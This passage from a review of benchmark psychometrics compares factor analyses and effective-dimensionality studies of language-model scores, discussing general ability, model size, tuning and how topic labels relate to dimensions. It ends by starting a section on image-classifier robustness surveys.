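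The twelve tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for ability tests in people. The correlations were higher partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve were subsets of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, and the three composites of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or more.

Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower abilities, but that model produced impossible negative variances, so they ran exploratory analyses instead. Parallel analysis indicated one dimension, but a one-factor model fit poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index (a relative of the CFI, with the same threshold) of 0.81. Adding a second factor raised it only to 0.87. Highly correlated pairs of tests seem to explain these results. The tests on European and American history correlated at 0.97, and two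 sentence-completion tests at 0.95. One factor can't reproduce correlations that high within particular pairs, but a pair of tests is too small to produce a component that parallel analysis would count.

Their final model had a general factor for all twelve tests, a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra correlations between pairs of tests. It fit much better (CFI 0.98), and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. But they adjusted the model to the same data they tested it on, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the structure beforehand. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or mostly achievement, meaning acquired expertise.

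In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a few numbers per model that would help with forecasting. They used 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Their eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

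The first three components held 97% of the variance, and the second and third accounted for about 17 percentage points of that. They would have accounted for only about 6 points if the variance outside the first component had been spread evenly over the other seven. So the table had some structure beyond its very strong general component.

### Newer leaderboards

In March 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which Zhu also used. The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to programming tasks in a terminal. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

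All ten loadings were high but unequal. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, loaded at 0.94, so the factor accounts for 89% of its variance. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, loaded at 0.77, so 41% of its variance comes from noise or from something the other benchmarks don't measure.

The research organisation Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so benchmarks in the same category were only slightly more correlated than benchmarks in different ones.

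This agreement is why the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written when Gemini 3 was Google's newest model, examines what the index leaves out. The analysis included benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, using each model's best result across reasoning settings. The first principal component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest were no larger than noise.

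The second component has positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on understanding video and on the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI connects this with Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding, which would mean that the second-largest difference among these models reflects one company's priorities.

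Maimon and colleagues derived their eight factors from scores they produced themselves. They ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, with three wordings of each prompt, and averaged the results. A language model graded the 19 tasks that called for free text. One factor groups everyday language tasks, such as spotting paraphrases and judging whether a film review is favourable. Others cover reading long documents, medical and legal knowledge, and graduate-level science. Every task had a uniqueness below 0.40, so the eight factors together account for more than 60% of the variance in each.

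Some of the eight factors are much weaker than others. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance even in the task that depends on it most. The truthful instruction-following factor depends heavily on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Among 60 models, a single score that extreme accounts for nearly half of the factor's variance.

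Even so, the solution was stable within this table. Maimon and colleagues measured stability by the angle between the original factor space and the one they got after removing models or tasks, with 0° meaning no change. Removing a random 30% of the models shifted the factors by less than 14°, and removing any one task by at most 2.4°. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and a ninth and tenth factor were redundant.

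Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and reconstructed those models' scores with a mean squared error of 0.10. For newer models, the error was between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpreted this as movement within the existing factor structure, but an error three or four times as large is also consistent with a structure that had begun to change.

### Why the counts differ

The studies made different choices at almost every step.

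| Study | Models × metrics | Models included | Rule for keeping dimensions | Dimensions | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | 21 without instruction tuning, 8 with | Hull method | 3 | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Public models on Hugging Face | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 × 8 | Base models | Variance covered and accuracy of predictions | 3 | 97%, of which the first held nearly 80% |
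| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 × 10 | Models on a current leaderboard | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on | Models with at least 8 scores | Parallel analysis | 1, and 1 borderline | About 50% for the first |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Instruction-tuned, mostly small | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 | At least 85% |

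The mean correlations allow a fairer comparison than the counts because they set a minimum for the first component's share of the variance. For the 27 tasks of Burnell and colleagues, with a mean correlation of 0.56, the minimum is $(1 + 26 \times 0.56)/27$, or 58%. So the table in which they found "three abilities" has a larger first component than the table in which Epoch AI found one dominant dimension. The two analyses differ mainly in how they divided up the variance. Burnell and colleagues rotated three factors so that each had its own set of tasks, which spreads a general tendency across all three.

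A dimension can appear only if some of the benchmarks depend on it. The language-modelling factor found by Burnell and colleagues rests on four tasks, three of which test next-word prediction, and none of the ten benchmarks in the 156-model table resembles them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that ten models' scores on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern test, correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This hints that the table's benchmarks also miss what Raven's matrices measure. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but a leaderboard with several such tests might well have needed a second factor.

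The number of columns also affects how easily an additional factor can pass the cutoff. Kaiser's cutoff, an eigenvalue of 1, is 10% of the variance in a table with ten columns but only 2.3% in one with 44. In the 156-model table, which had ten columns, the single factor had an eigenvalue of about 7.5 out of a total of ten, leaving about 2.5 for all the other components. Parallel analysis on a table of that shape requires a second component to have an eigenvalue of about 1.3, which is more than half of that remainder. In a table with 44 columns, three or four related tasks can be enough to produce a factor that passes Kaiser's rule.

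Correlations between benchmarks rise with the range of ability among the models compared. Suppose that each score is the sum of general capability and a benchmark-specific part with a variance of 1. If general capability has a variance of 4 across the models, two benchmarks correlate at $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. If an analyst keeps only similar models and that variance drops to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, although the benchmarks are the same. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer's period-by-period analysis is one way to deal with this.

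The range of dates may also explain a discrepancy between Epoch's figures. With standardised columns, a typical correlation of 0.73 implies that the first component explains more than 70% of the variance, but the component analysis found about half. That analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023. Unlike the correlation study, it also did not require every pair of benchmarks to have models in common.

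Analysing base and instruction-tuned models together can add a dimension. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. Training a model to answer questions may make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so scores for the two abilities will diverge in a table that contains both kinds of model and both kinds of task. But the type of model alone doesn't determine the number of dimensions. Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their analysis on instruction-tuned models.

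Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of the scores in their table, so imputation can hardly have affected their result. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, this procedure makes the family look more uniform than it is and could strengthen the second component. A comparison with random data corrects for that only if the random tables have the same gaps and are imputed in the same way. The description of the factor analysis of the 156-model table does not mention missing scores, although Zhu found that they are common on that leaderboard.

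Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule, two methods for deciding how many factors to keep, give very different answers for a table with 60 rows and 44 columns. If the table contained only random numbers, well over a dozen of its eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would exceed 3. Parallel analysis would therefore probably have kept fewer than the eight factors of Maimon and colleagues. But it can be too strict when the first component accounts for most of the variance, because little variance is then left for the later components, and their eigenvalues are still compared with those from random tables, where no component is so dominant.

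Maimon and colleagues differ from the one-factor studies on each of these choices. They used four times as many metrics, including easy classification tasks and tests of bias and toxicity. Most of their open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and came from developers with very different training recipes, while the 156 models came from a leaderboard of current systems. They ran the tests themselves instead of collecting patchy published scores. They also used a more permissive rule for retaining factors and a varimax rotation, which does not allow for a general factor. More varied tasks are a good reason to find more dimensions, but the retention rule and the rotation would have raised the number of separate skills even with the same tasks.

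The results also depended on the extraction method. When Maimon and colleagues replaced factor analysis with principal components, the strongest dimension hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical loadings. For other dimensions the similarity fell as low as 0.29, and several components each depended mostly on a single task. Analysts who use different methods can therefore expect to agree about the general dimension but disagree about the smaller ones.

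### Variance that is real but thinly spread

When an analyst keeps only one dimension, the variance left out can be more than noise. A table in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) shows this. It is unusual in covering far more metrics (950) than open models (14). Each metric is based on one criterion for judging text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, rather than on a benchmark total. One model labels texts by the criterion, and another sees the labelled examples and writes down the rule it infers. The score measures how well the inferred rule reproduces the labels on new texts.

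The first component explained 80% of the variance, compared with 9% in shuffled data, and correlated at 0.95 with a separate index of the models' capability. The second component explained 5%. A one-dimensional fit had an error of 0.082, about three times the typical measurement error of 0.027. If the scores contained only one dimension and measurement error, the two errors should have been about equal.

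Most of the remaining fifth of the variance reflects real differences between models, but Spangher and colleagues found it scattered over many small components. For example, one model might be unusually good at recognising comic timing and another at recognising a well-sourced news story. If hundreds of such differences are uncorrelated, none of them is a second capability.

Even the 5% component may reflect the shape of the score curves rather than an ability. It separates criteria on which scores level off as models get stronger from criteria on which scores keep rising. When some metrics follow a curve, principal component analysis needs an extra component to fit it, even if only one underlying quantity is changing. This could easily happen on a leaderboard where the best models have reached the ceiling of the older benchmarks but are still improving on the newer ones.

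The older data of Ilić and Gignac also contain variance that neither the general factor nor noise explains. The general factor left 34% of the variance unexplained, while noise made up only about 3% of the variance in a typical test, given a median reliability of 0.97. Their narrower factor for knowledge and reading accounts for part of the remainder, and much of the rest must be specific to single tests or pairs of tests. Benchmark totals can't show what it consists of, because they add up results from individual questions, where any finer structure would appear.

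### Redundancy, prediction and cause

These analyses are most useful for avoiding unnecessary testing. Maimon and colleagues chose 12 of their 44 tasks, ran 20 held-out models on only those tasks, and reconstructed the other scores with a mean squared error of 0.095. Two sentiment tests and a common-sense test were largely redundant, while a grammar test, a truthfulness test and a set of graduate-level science questions added more new information. However, the factors reconstructed scores poorly for BLOOMZ-1b7, a small model with an unusual training history.

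Ruan and colleagues went further and predicted tasks outside their table. They modelled the accuracy $Y_m$ of model $m$ on a new task as an S-shaped function of its scores $S$ on three components:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_{m1} + \beta_2 S_{m2} + \beta_3 S_{m3} + \alpha)$$

In the standard set-up, Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights on 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models that had used more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump once models reached a certain size. The three components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1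 405B, and the predictions held up well.

They similarly used the results of weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks. These predictions relied heavily on programming ability. Using three components consistently gave some of the best predictions, even though the first alone explained nearly 80% of the variance. The smaller components were useful for particular tasks, which fits Zhu's distinction between a dimension's size and its usefulness.

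Extra dimensions don't always improve agreement with human ratings. Maimon and colleagues compared 13 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with about 0.86 for the plain average of the task scores.

These forecasts don't require the components to be causes. Within each model family that Ruan and colleagues examined, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Using more compute therefore raises many scores at once, which is enough to produce a large first component even if a model uses entirely separate mechanisms to do mathematics and read history passages. Epoch AI asks whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent", and notes that benchmark scores would look about the same either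 way.

Correlations between factors and the properties of models don't settle whether the dimensions are separable. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with their general factor and at only 0.11 with the narrower one. But larger models are usually trained on more data and by better-funded developers, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of size. The link between instruction tuning and weaker language modelling is also confounded. Five of the eight tuned models in Burnell and colleagues' table were OpenAI's InstructGPT models, so the effect of tuning is hard to separate from everything else that OpenAI did differently. To find out whether tuning improves reasoning at the expense of predicting text, a developer would have to tune a copy of a base model and test both versions on both abilities.

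## Studies that test a stated structure or analyse single questions

Researchers can avoid some limits of the exploratory studies in two ways. They can state a structure before looking at the correlations, then test it against the data. They can also analyse answers to single questions instead of benchmark totals, to check whether a benchmark's questions measure the same thing.

An exploratory analysis always produces some set of factors, but a structure stated in advance can be contradicted by the data. For example, if each benchmark measures one ability and those abilities are unrelated, then results on questions from different benchmarks should not correlate, which anyone with the models' answers can check.

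Single questions matter because averaging hides most of what distinguishes them. Suppose that any two questions in an exam correlate at only $r = 0.05$ across models, whatever their subjects. The totals for two subjects with $n$ questions each then correlate at

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which is 0.98 for 800 questions. The two totals look like copies of each other, although a model's result on one question gives almost no information about its result on the next.

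MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, shows a similar pattern. Sha and Zhao found that its 14 subject totals correlate at 0.95 on average, and mathematics and physics at 0.99. The effective dimensionality is 1.1 for the subject totals but 6.8 for the 12,257 single questions, answered by 47 models. Ilić and Gignac's knowledge composites also averaged many questions, so the near-perfect agreement between them is weaker evidence for a single ability than it appears. The 6.8 includes the noise in single answers, so it is not a count of skills either. On a similar set of questions with 118 models, the effective dimensionality was 20.8.

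### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues tested stated structures on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran public models on six benchmarks. Their data cover 4,287 submissions up to March 2025 and about 88 million answers. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions; and MuSR, which requires a model to combine clues from a long text.

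The six benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many for one factor model. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark and fitted six structures to the tetrachoric correlations. They repeated this 400 times with new questions to check whether the results depended on a few odd ones.

| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
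| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every question | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, with a general factor behind those abilities | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus one specific factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
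| Correlated bifactor | The same, with specific factors free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The last column gives AUC, which measures how well a fitted structure predicts answers not used in fitting. AUC is the chance that the structure assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Independent factors fit far worse than any other structure tested, which confirms the exploratory finding that benchmarks overlap heavily. A single general factor fits much better, and adding specific factors improves the fit again. But no structure reaches the conventional CFI of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues object that such thresholds come from studies with 200 to 500 subjects and fewer than 30 variables, and may not carry over to thousands of models. Still, the bifactor structure is only the best of the six tested, and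 another could fit much better.

The bifactor structure is the only one of the six that does well on both criteria, but prediction alone would not have favoured it. Independent factors reach the same AUC of 0.95, because a model's ability on MATH is enough to predict its other MATH answers, without any information about how MATH relates to IFEval.

### Why the best fit predicts badly

The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts much worse than the plain bifactor structure. Its good fit is expected, because the plain structure fixes the 15 correlations among the six specific factors at zero, and freeing them can only bring the implied correlations closer to the observed ones.

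Hardy and colleagues attribute the poor prediction to overfitting, in which the extra freedom lets the model fit accidental patterns in the questions that happened to be drawn. Their scrambling test, which randomly reassigns questions to benchmarks, supports this, because the correlated bifactor fits almost as well with random groups as with real ones. On average across the samples, a single general factor had a CFI of 0.760, the plain bifactor 0.843 and the correlated bifactor 0.886. With scrambled labels, the plain bifactor fell to 0.797 and the correlated one only to 0.869. The real benchmark labels therefore account for more than half of the plain bifactor's advantage over a single factor, but only about an eighth of the correlated bifactor's.

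Letting the specific factors correlate probably harms prediction by making the ability estimates less accurate. To predict a model's answer, the analyst first estimates its abilities from its other answers. When specific factors can correlate, the estimate for one benchmark depends partly on results from the others, which adds errors if those correlations are accidental. The correlated-factors structure also has 15 free correlations, and it predicts worst of all.

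Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Fifteen extra parameters are few for a sample of about 3,000 models, and a structure that contains a general factor should predict at least roughly as well as a general factor alone. But the correlated bifactor's median AUC across the question samples was 0.58, close to guessing, against 0.87 for the single factor. Its median absolute error was 0.24, no worse than the plain bifactor's. This combination suggests that the estimation of individual abilities failed in many samples. If so, the low AUC is weak evidence that the specific abilities are uncorrelated. Hardy and colleagues expect that the richer structure would fit better with more questions per benchmark, and they prefer the plain bifactor as a compromise between fit, prediction and simplicity.

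Most of the specific factors also have low reliability, which is the share of variance in an ability estimate that isn't error. In the plain bifactor structure, reliability was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the MATH factor, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four, including MMLU-Pro and BBH. When each benchmark had its own factor and there was no general factor, reliability was 0.69 for MMLU-Pro and 0.62 for BBH. Most of what those two benchmarks measure consistently is therefore the general factor.

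Sha and Zhao reached a similar result from the leaderboard's totals, without stating a structure. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96. The effective dimensionality of the six totals was 1.7. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. On this leaderboard, instruction following is therefore the strongest candidate for a dimension separate from general ability, followed by mathematics.

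### Dependence between questions that no structure explains

All six structures assume local independence between questions. Hardy and colleagues checked this for each pair of questions, using a score test that estimates how much the fit would improve if the pair's residuals could correlate, and roughly how large that correlation would be. They then averaged the estimates over the question samples to find patterns that don't depend on particular questions.

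The patterns persisted under every structure. Questions from different benchmarks were generally more closely related than any of the structures implied. The clearest exception was MuSR and IFEval, whose questions were less closely related than the structures implied.

Two questions may have extra covariance because they share content, or because both depend on a trait that no benchmark is meant to measure, such as a tendency to ignore the required answer format. If they depend on such a trait with strengths 0.4 and 0.5, and the trait has a variance of 1 across models, it adds $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ to their covariance. This could happen even if one question were from mathematics and the other from science, with no subject matter in common. The score test detects the extra covariance but doesn't identify which cause produced it.

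In research on people, bifactor models tend to absorb leftover local dependence like this and exaggerate the general factor. Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. A large general factor on this leaderboard could therefore reflect some shared formatting trouble as well as shared ability.

### Contributors, size and tuning

The exploratory studies found that larger models score higher on the general factor, but they could not easily separate size from other differences between models. Hardy and colleagues first divided the variance in the leaderboard's benchmark scores by source. About 43% came from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which have no bearing on how models differ. Contributors accounted for about 9%, the models' architecture for 4%, and the type of tuning and deployment for 2%. The rest came from combinations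 of these sources and a residual of 15%.

"Contributor" here means the account that submitted the model, combined with records of whether the model or its base is still available. It stands in for things the leaderboard does not record, such as training data and tuning recipes. When Hardy and colleagues left out the combinations, the 9% rose to between 14% and 16%, depending on how finely they divided the categories. The contributor accounted for more variance than the architecture in every version of the analysis. Contributors often submit several versions of one model, so their share is also a sign that the rows are not independent.

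A separate calculation links about 40% of the variance to size. This includes both the average effect of size and differences in how much size helps, for example between benchmarks. The average effect alone explains only 13.5% of the variance, or 26% once differences in benchmark difficulty are set aside. The 40% and the 9% can't be added together, because contributors also differ in how much their models gain from size.

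To see which abilities size affects, Hardy and colleagues added model size and tuning to the bifactor model as predictors of each factor. On the scale of the fitted abilities, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor and 0.52 in the MMLU-Pro factor. For the other five specific factors, the change was within 0.13 of zero. By contrast, a chat template, the formatting that usually accompanies instruction tuning, was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a fall of 0.22 in the general factor.

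Model size is associated with general ability but hardly with instruction following, while having a chat template shows the reverse pattern. Together these results would come close to the two-way test for separable properties if a researcher had produced them by experiment. But contributors chose the sizes and templates, and models with a chat template may differ from the others in many unrecorded ways.

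In an exploratory analysis, Ilić and Gignac found only a weak correlation between the number of parameters and their narrower factor for knowledge and reading. In the newer data, however, the knowledge benchmark, MMLU-Pro, is the only one whose specific factor clearly grows with size. The two factors cover different questions, and only the newer analysis adjusts for contributor and tuning, so the older correlation does not show that size does little for knowledge beyond general ability.

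The chat-template figure for MuSR was −1.03, which Hardy and colleagues say may reflect a trade-off between following instructions and looser reasoning. That estimate was unstable, with a reliability of 0.47 compared with 0.99 for IFEval. If the trade-off is real, it would help explain why the six structures overestimated the relationship between MuSR and IFEval questions.

### Putting size before ability

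Kearns builds the distinction between size and ability into the factor model itself. In an ordinary factor analysis, the only causes of a score are unobserved factors and error. Size affects almost every score, so the largest factor may simply stand in for it. Kearns instead lets each factor depend on the number of parameters $n_i$ of model $i$:

$$f_{im} = w_m \ln n_i + e_{im}$$

The first term is the part of ability $m$ expected from a model of that size. The second is how far the model is above or below that expectation.

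The data cover 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 tasks from BBH, such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical expressions. Model size alone predicted performance on some tasks much better than on others. A logistic curve explained 52% of the variance in performance on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

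Before fitting the full model, Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores and recomputed the correlations. The mean rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, out of a possible 19. Size therefore accounts for part of the general tendency in these scores, but a substantial part remains among models of equal size. Parallel analysis indicated five factors before the adjustment and six after.

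Kearns then compared four five-factor models, with and without model size and with and without the logit transformation. In the model with neither, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the model with both, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size, which the new model removes.

The comparison doesn't support that reading very well. With the logit transformation but no size term, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the full model's three factors. And because the factors can correlate with one another, a general ability could still underlie all of them.

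Zhu's logit transformation, by contrast, made the first factor more dominant. The two analyses differ in tasks, models and number of factors, and only Kearns's transformation corrects for guessing. Together they show that a result such as "one factor explains 72%" can depend as much on the scale of the scores as on the models.

The size term modestly improved the fit overall. Among the models on the logit scale, adding it slightly worsened the RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068, but clearly improved two criteria that weigh a model's likelihood against its number of parameters. Both criteria would improve even if size only helped to predict the scores, so they can't establish that size comes first causally, and Kearns does not claim that they do.

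Kearns also tested prediction by taking each task in turn, estimating abilities from the other 18, fitting a line to the weakest 80% of scores on the missing task, and predicting the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 with the new abilities, 1.47 with principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 with model size alone. The new abilities did better than the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and about 70% of the average gain came from a single task, on reasoning about sequences of events. The test does show that scores on other tasks contain much information that model size does not.

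Kearns's five factors also help to explain why Hardy and colleagues found low reliability for the specific factor for BBH. A specific factor can only represent something that all of a benchmark's questions share beyond general ability. If BBH contains several small groups of related tasks, a single factor will miss them, so its low reliability doesn't mean that BBH measures only general ability.

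### Twenty-two benchmarks compared

Sha and Zhao extended the analysis of single questions to many more benchmarks. They computed the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks in eight areas, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. The values ranged from 1.2 to 33. Seven of the tables had between three and seven rows, because they contained only subtotals or whole benchmark scores, and their values could not have been high. The larger tables include these:

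| Benchmark | Content | Questions × models | Effective dimensionality | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Practical programming with software libraries | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 34.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 subjects | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 36.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | 37.0% |
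| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Calling software tools | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 81.0% |

Sha and Zhao put the number of reproducible dimensions in BigCodeBench at two or three, well below the value of 29. Eight components passed a shuffling test on this coding benchmark, but few recurred across random halves of the models. The first component was 12 times as large as its shuffled counterpart, while the eighth was only 1.03 times as large.

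Simulations show why the raw figure is so high. Sha and Zhao generated pass/fail answers from models with 1 to 20 true abilities. The effective dimensionality ranked the simulated datasets almost correctly, but it was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of abilities, and the excess was worst when there were few abilities. Chance variation in each answer spreads thinly over many components and inflates the estimate.

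The value also depends on the number of models. With only 10 models, BigCodeBench's value falls from 29 to 7. To compare benchmarks fairly, Sha and Zhao cut several of them to 300 questions and 50 models. BigCodeBench then scored 19.7, SWE-bench Verified 7.5 and the function-calling benchmark 1.5. The order of the benchmarks is thus more trustworthy than their values, and BigCodeBench seems to distinguish models in more ways than the others.

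The number of dimensions also varies with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by overall score and analysed the six benchmark totals for 500 models at a time. The effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. The fall in the middle remained when they gave every benchmark the same variance within each group, so a narrower spread of scores can't explain it. They suggest that the best models differ more because their developers have emphasised different things. An exploratory study of a whole leaderboard averages over these differences between weaker and stronger models.

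Results on single tasks, unlike benchmark totals, also let researchers check whether a trend is false. On SWE-bench Verified, the effective dimensionality fell by 28% as agents improved from solving 25% of the tasks to solving 66%. This does not necessarily mean that newer agents had become more alike, because a task that nearly every agent solves can no longer separate them. Sha and Zhao found 70 tasks whose variance had hardly changed between the earlier and later agents, and the trend disappeared among those tasks.

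After general ability, the second component in these tables plausibly identifies a kind of model at least as clearly as it identifies a skill. On SWE-bench Verified, it separates pre-2025 agents from later ones with an AUC of 0.97. On BigCodeBench, it separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones with an AUC of 0.94. Both results resemble Epoch AI's finding that the second-largest difference between models corresponded to which company made them.

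### Why topic labels are a poor guide

Sha and Zhao found seven clusters of very different sizes among the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. One cluster contains six categories that require a model to choose or combine several tools, and another contains five that involve a conversation. The two web-search categories correlate at 0.91. The category that tests whether a model recognises that none of the available tools fits a real user's request correlates negatively with most of the others. A model that calls tools readily would do badly on this category but well on most others.

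Seven clusters are compatible with an effective dimensionality of 1.5 because the two numbers measure different things. Clustering counts groups, however little they contribute to the overall differences between models. The participation ratio weights each component by the square of its share of the variance. With 81% of the variance in the first component and 5% in the second, these two alone put the ratio close to $1/(0.81^2 + 0.05^2)$, or 1.5. Parallel analysis keeps three components in the same data. The effective dimensionality therefore isn't an upper bound on the number of real dimensions in this benchmark, although Sha and Zhao generally treat it as one.

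Averaging affects this benchmark differently from MMLU-Pro. The second component explains 26% of the variance among category totals but only 5% among single questions. One likely reason is that totals give every category equal weight, so a small, unusual category counts as much as a large, typical one. Combining questions into totals therefore hides dimensions in MMLU-Pro and magnifies them here, so analysts cannot apply one general correction to the exploratory results.

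Among 12 benchmarks with an explicit list of task types, the number of types had a rank correlation of −0.04 with effective dimensionality. Removing BigCodeBench, which has one task-type label and the highest effective dimensionality, raises the correlation to +0.96. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because several of the benchmarks have few rows, which limits how many dimensions they can show. Sha and Zhao therefore draw no firm conclusion from the correlation, and the evidence against labels comes from individual benchmarks.

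This is because a topic label describes what a question is about, while a dimension depends on which models answer it correctly. If more training improves performance in both physics and economics, the same models will lead in both, and the two subjects will form one dimension. Conversely, models can fail two programming tasks for unrelated reasons even if both tasks use the same library. One task might require careful handling of dates, while the instructions for the other might include an important condition that is easy to miss.

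Sha and Zhao tested this on BigCodeBench. A hundred tasks that all use pandas, a library for handling tables of data, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap in libraries had a correlation of just 0.06 with how similarly models performed on the two tasks. When they instead picked the hundred tasks with the most similar patterns of success, effective dimensionality fell to about 10. This selection was bound to lower it, because a low effective dimensionality means that the patterns are similar.

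The cause of the differences is less certain. Library overlap, difficulty and solution length together explained 10.6% of the variation in correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the tasks' logical structure, which they did not measure, but much of it could be noise. With 153 models, unrelated tasks would show an average absolute correlation of about 0.06 by chance, and the observed average was only 0.13. Testers could run every model several times on the same tasks to estimate how much of each model's pattern of results repeats, since only the part that repeats could reflect a skill.

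## Surveys of robustness across image classifiers

Leaderboards for language models mostly record accuracy under ordinary conditions, so they can't show whether robustness is separate from capability. Researchers have tested the robustness of image classifiers for much longer. Since 2020, they have run large collections of published classifiers on corrupted photographs, drawings, video frames and images altered by an attacker. These surveys show how much information a robustness score adds beyond a model's ordinary accuracy.

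### One component beyond accuracy

In an early survey, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tested 39 models from 12 groups on 23 robustness metrics. The standard image classifier was then a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. The test data included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, corrupted images and video frames. The researchers also tested the models on 19 transfer tasks, in which a model adapts to a new kind of image from 1,000 labelled examples.

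All the robustness metrics had high rank correlations with one another. To see what each one added, Djolonga and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a model's group from its scores. Most metrics hardly improved on guesses from ImageNet accuracy alone. Metrics based on new photographs or video helped somewhat more than those based on altered ImageNet pictures.

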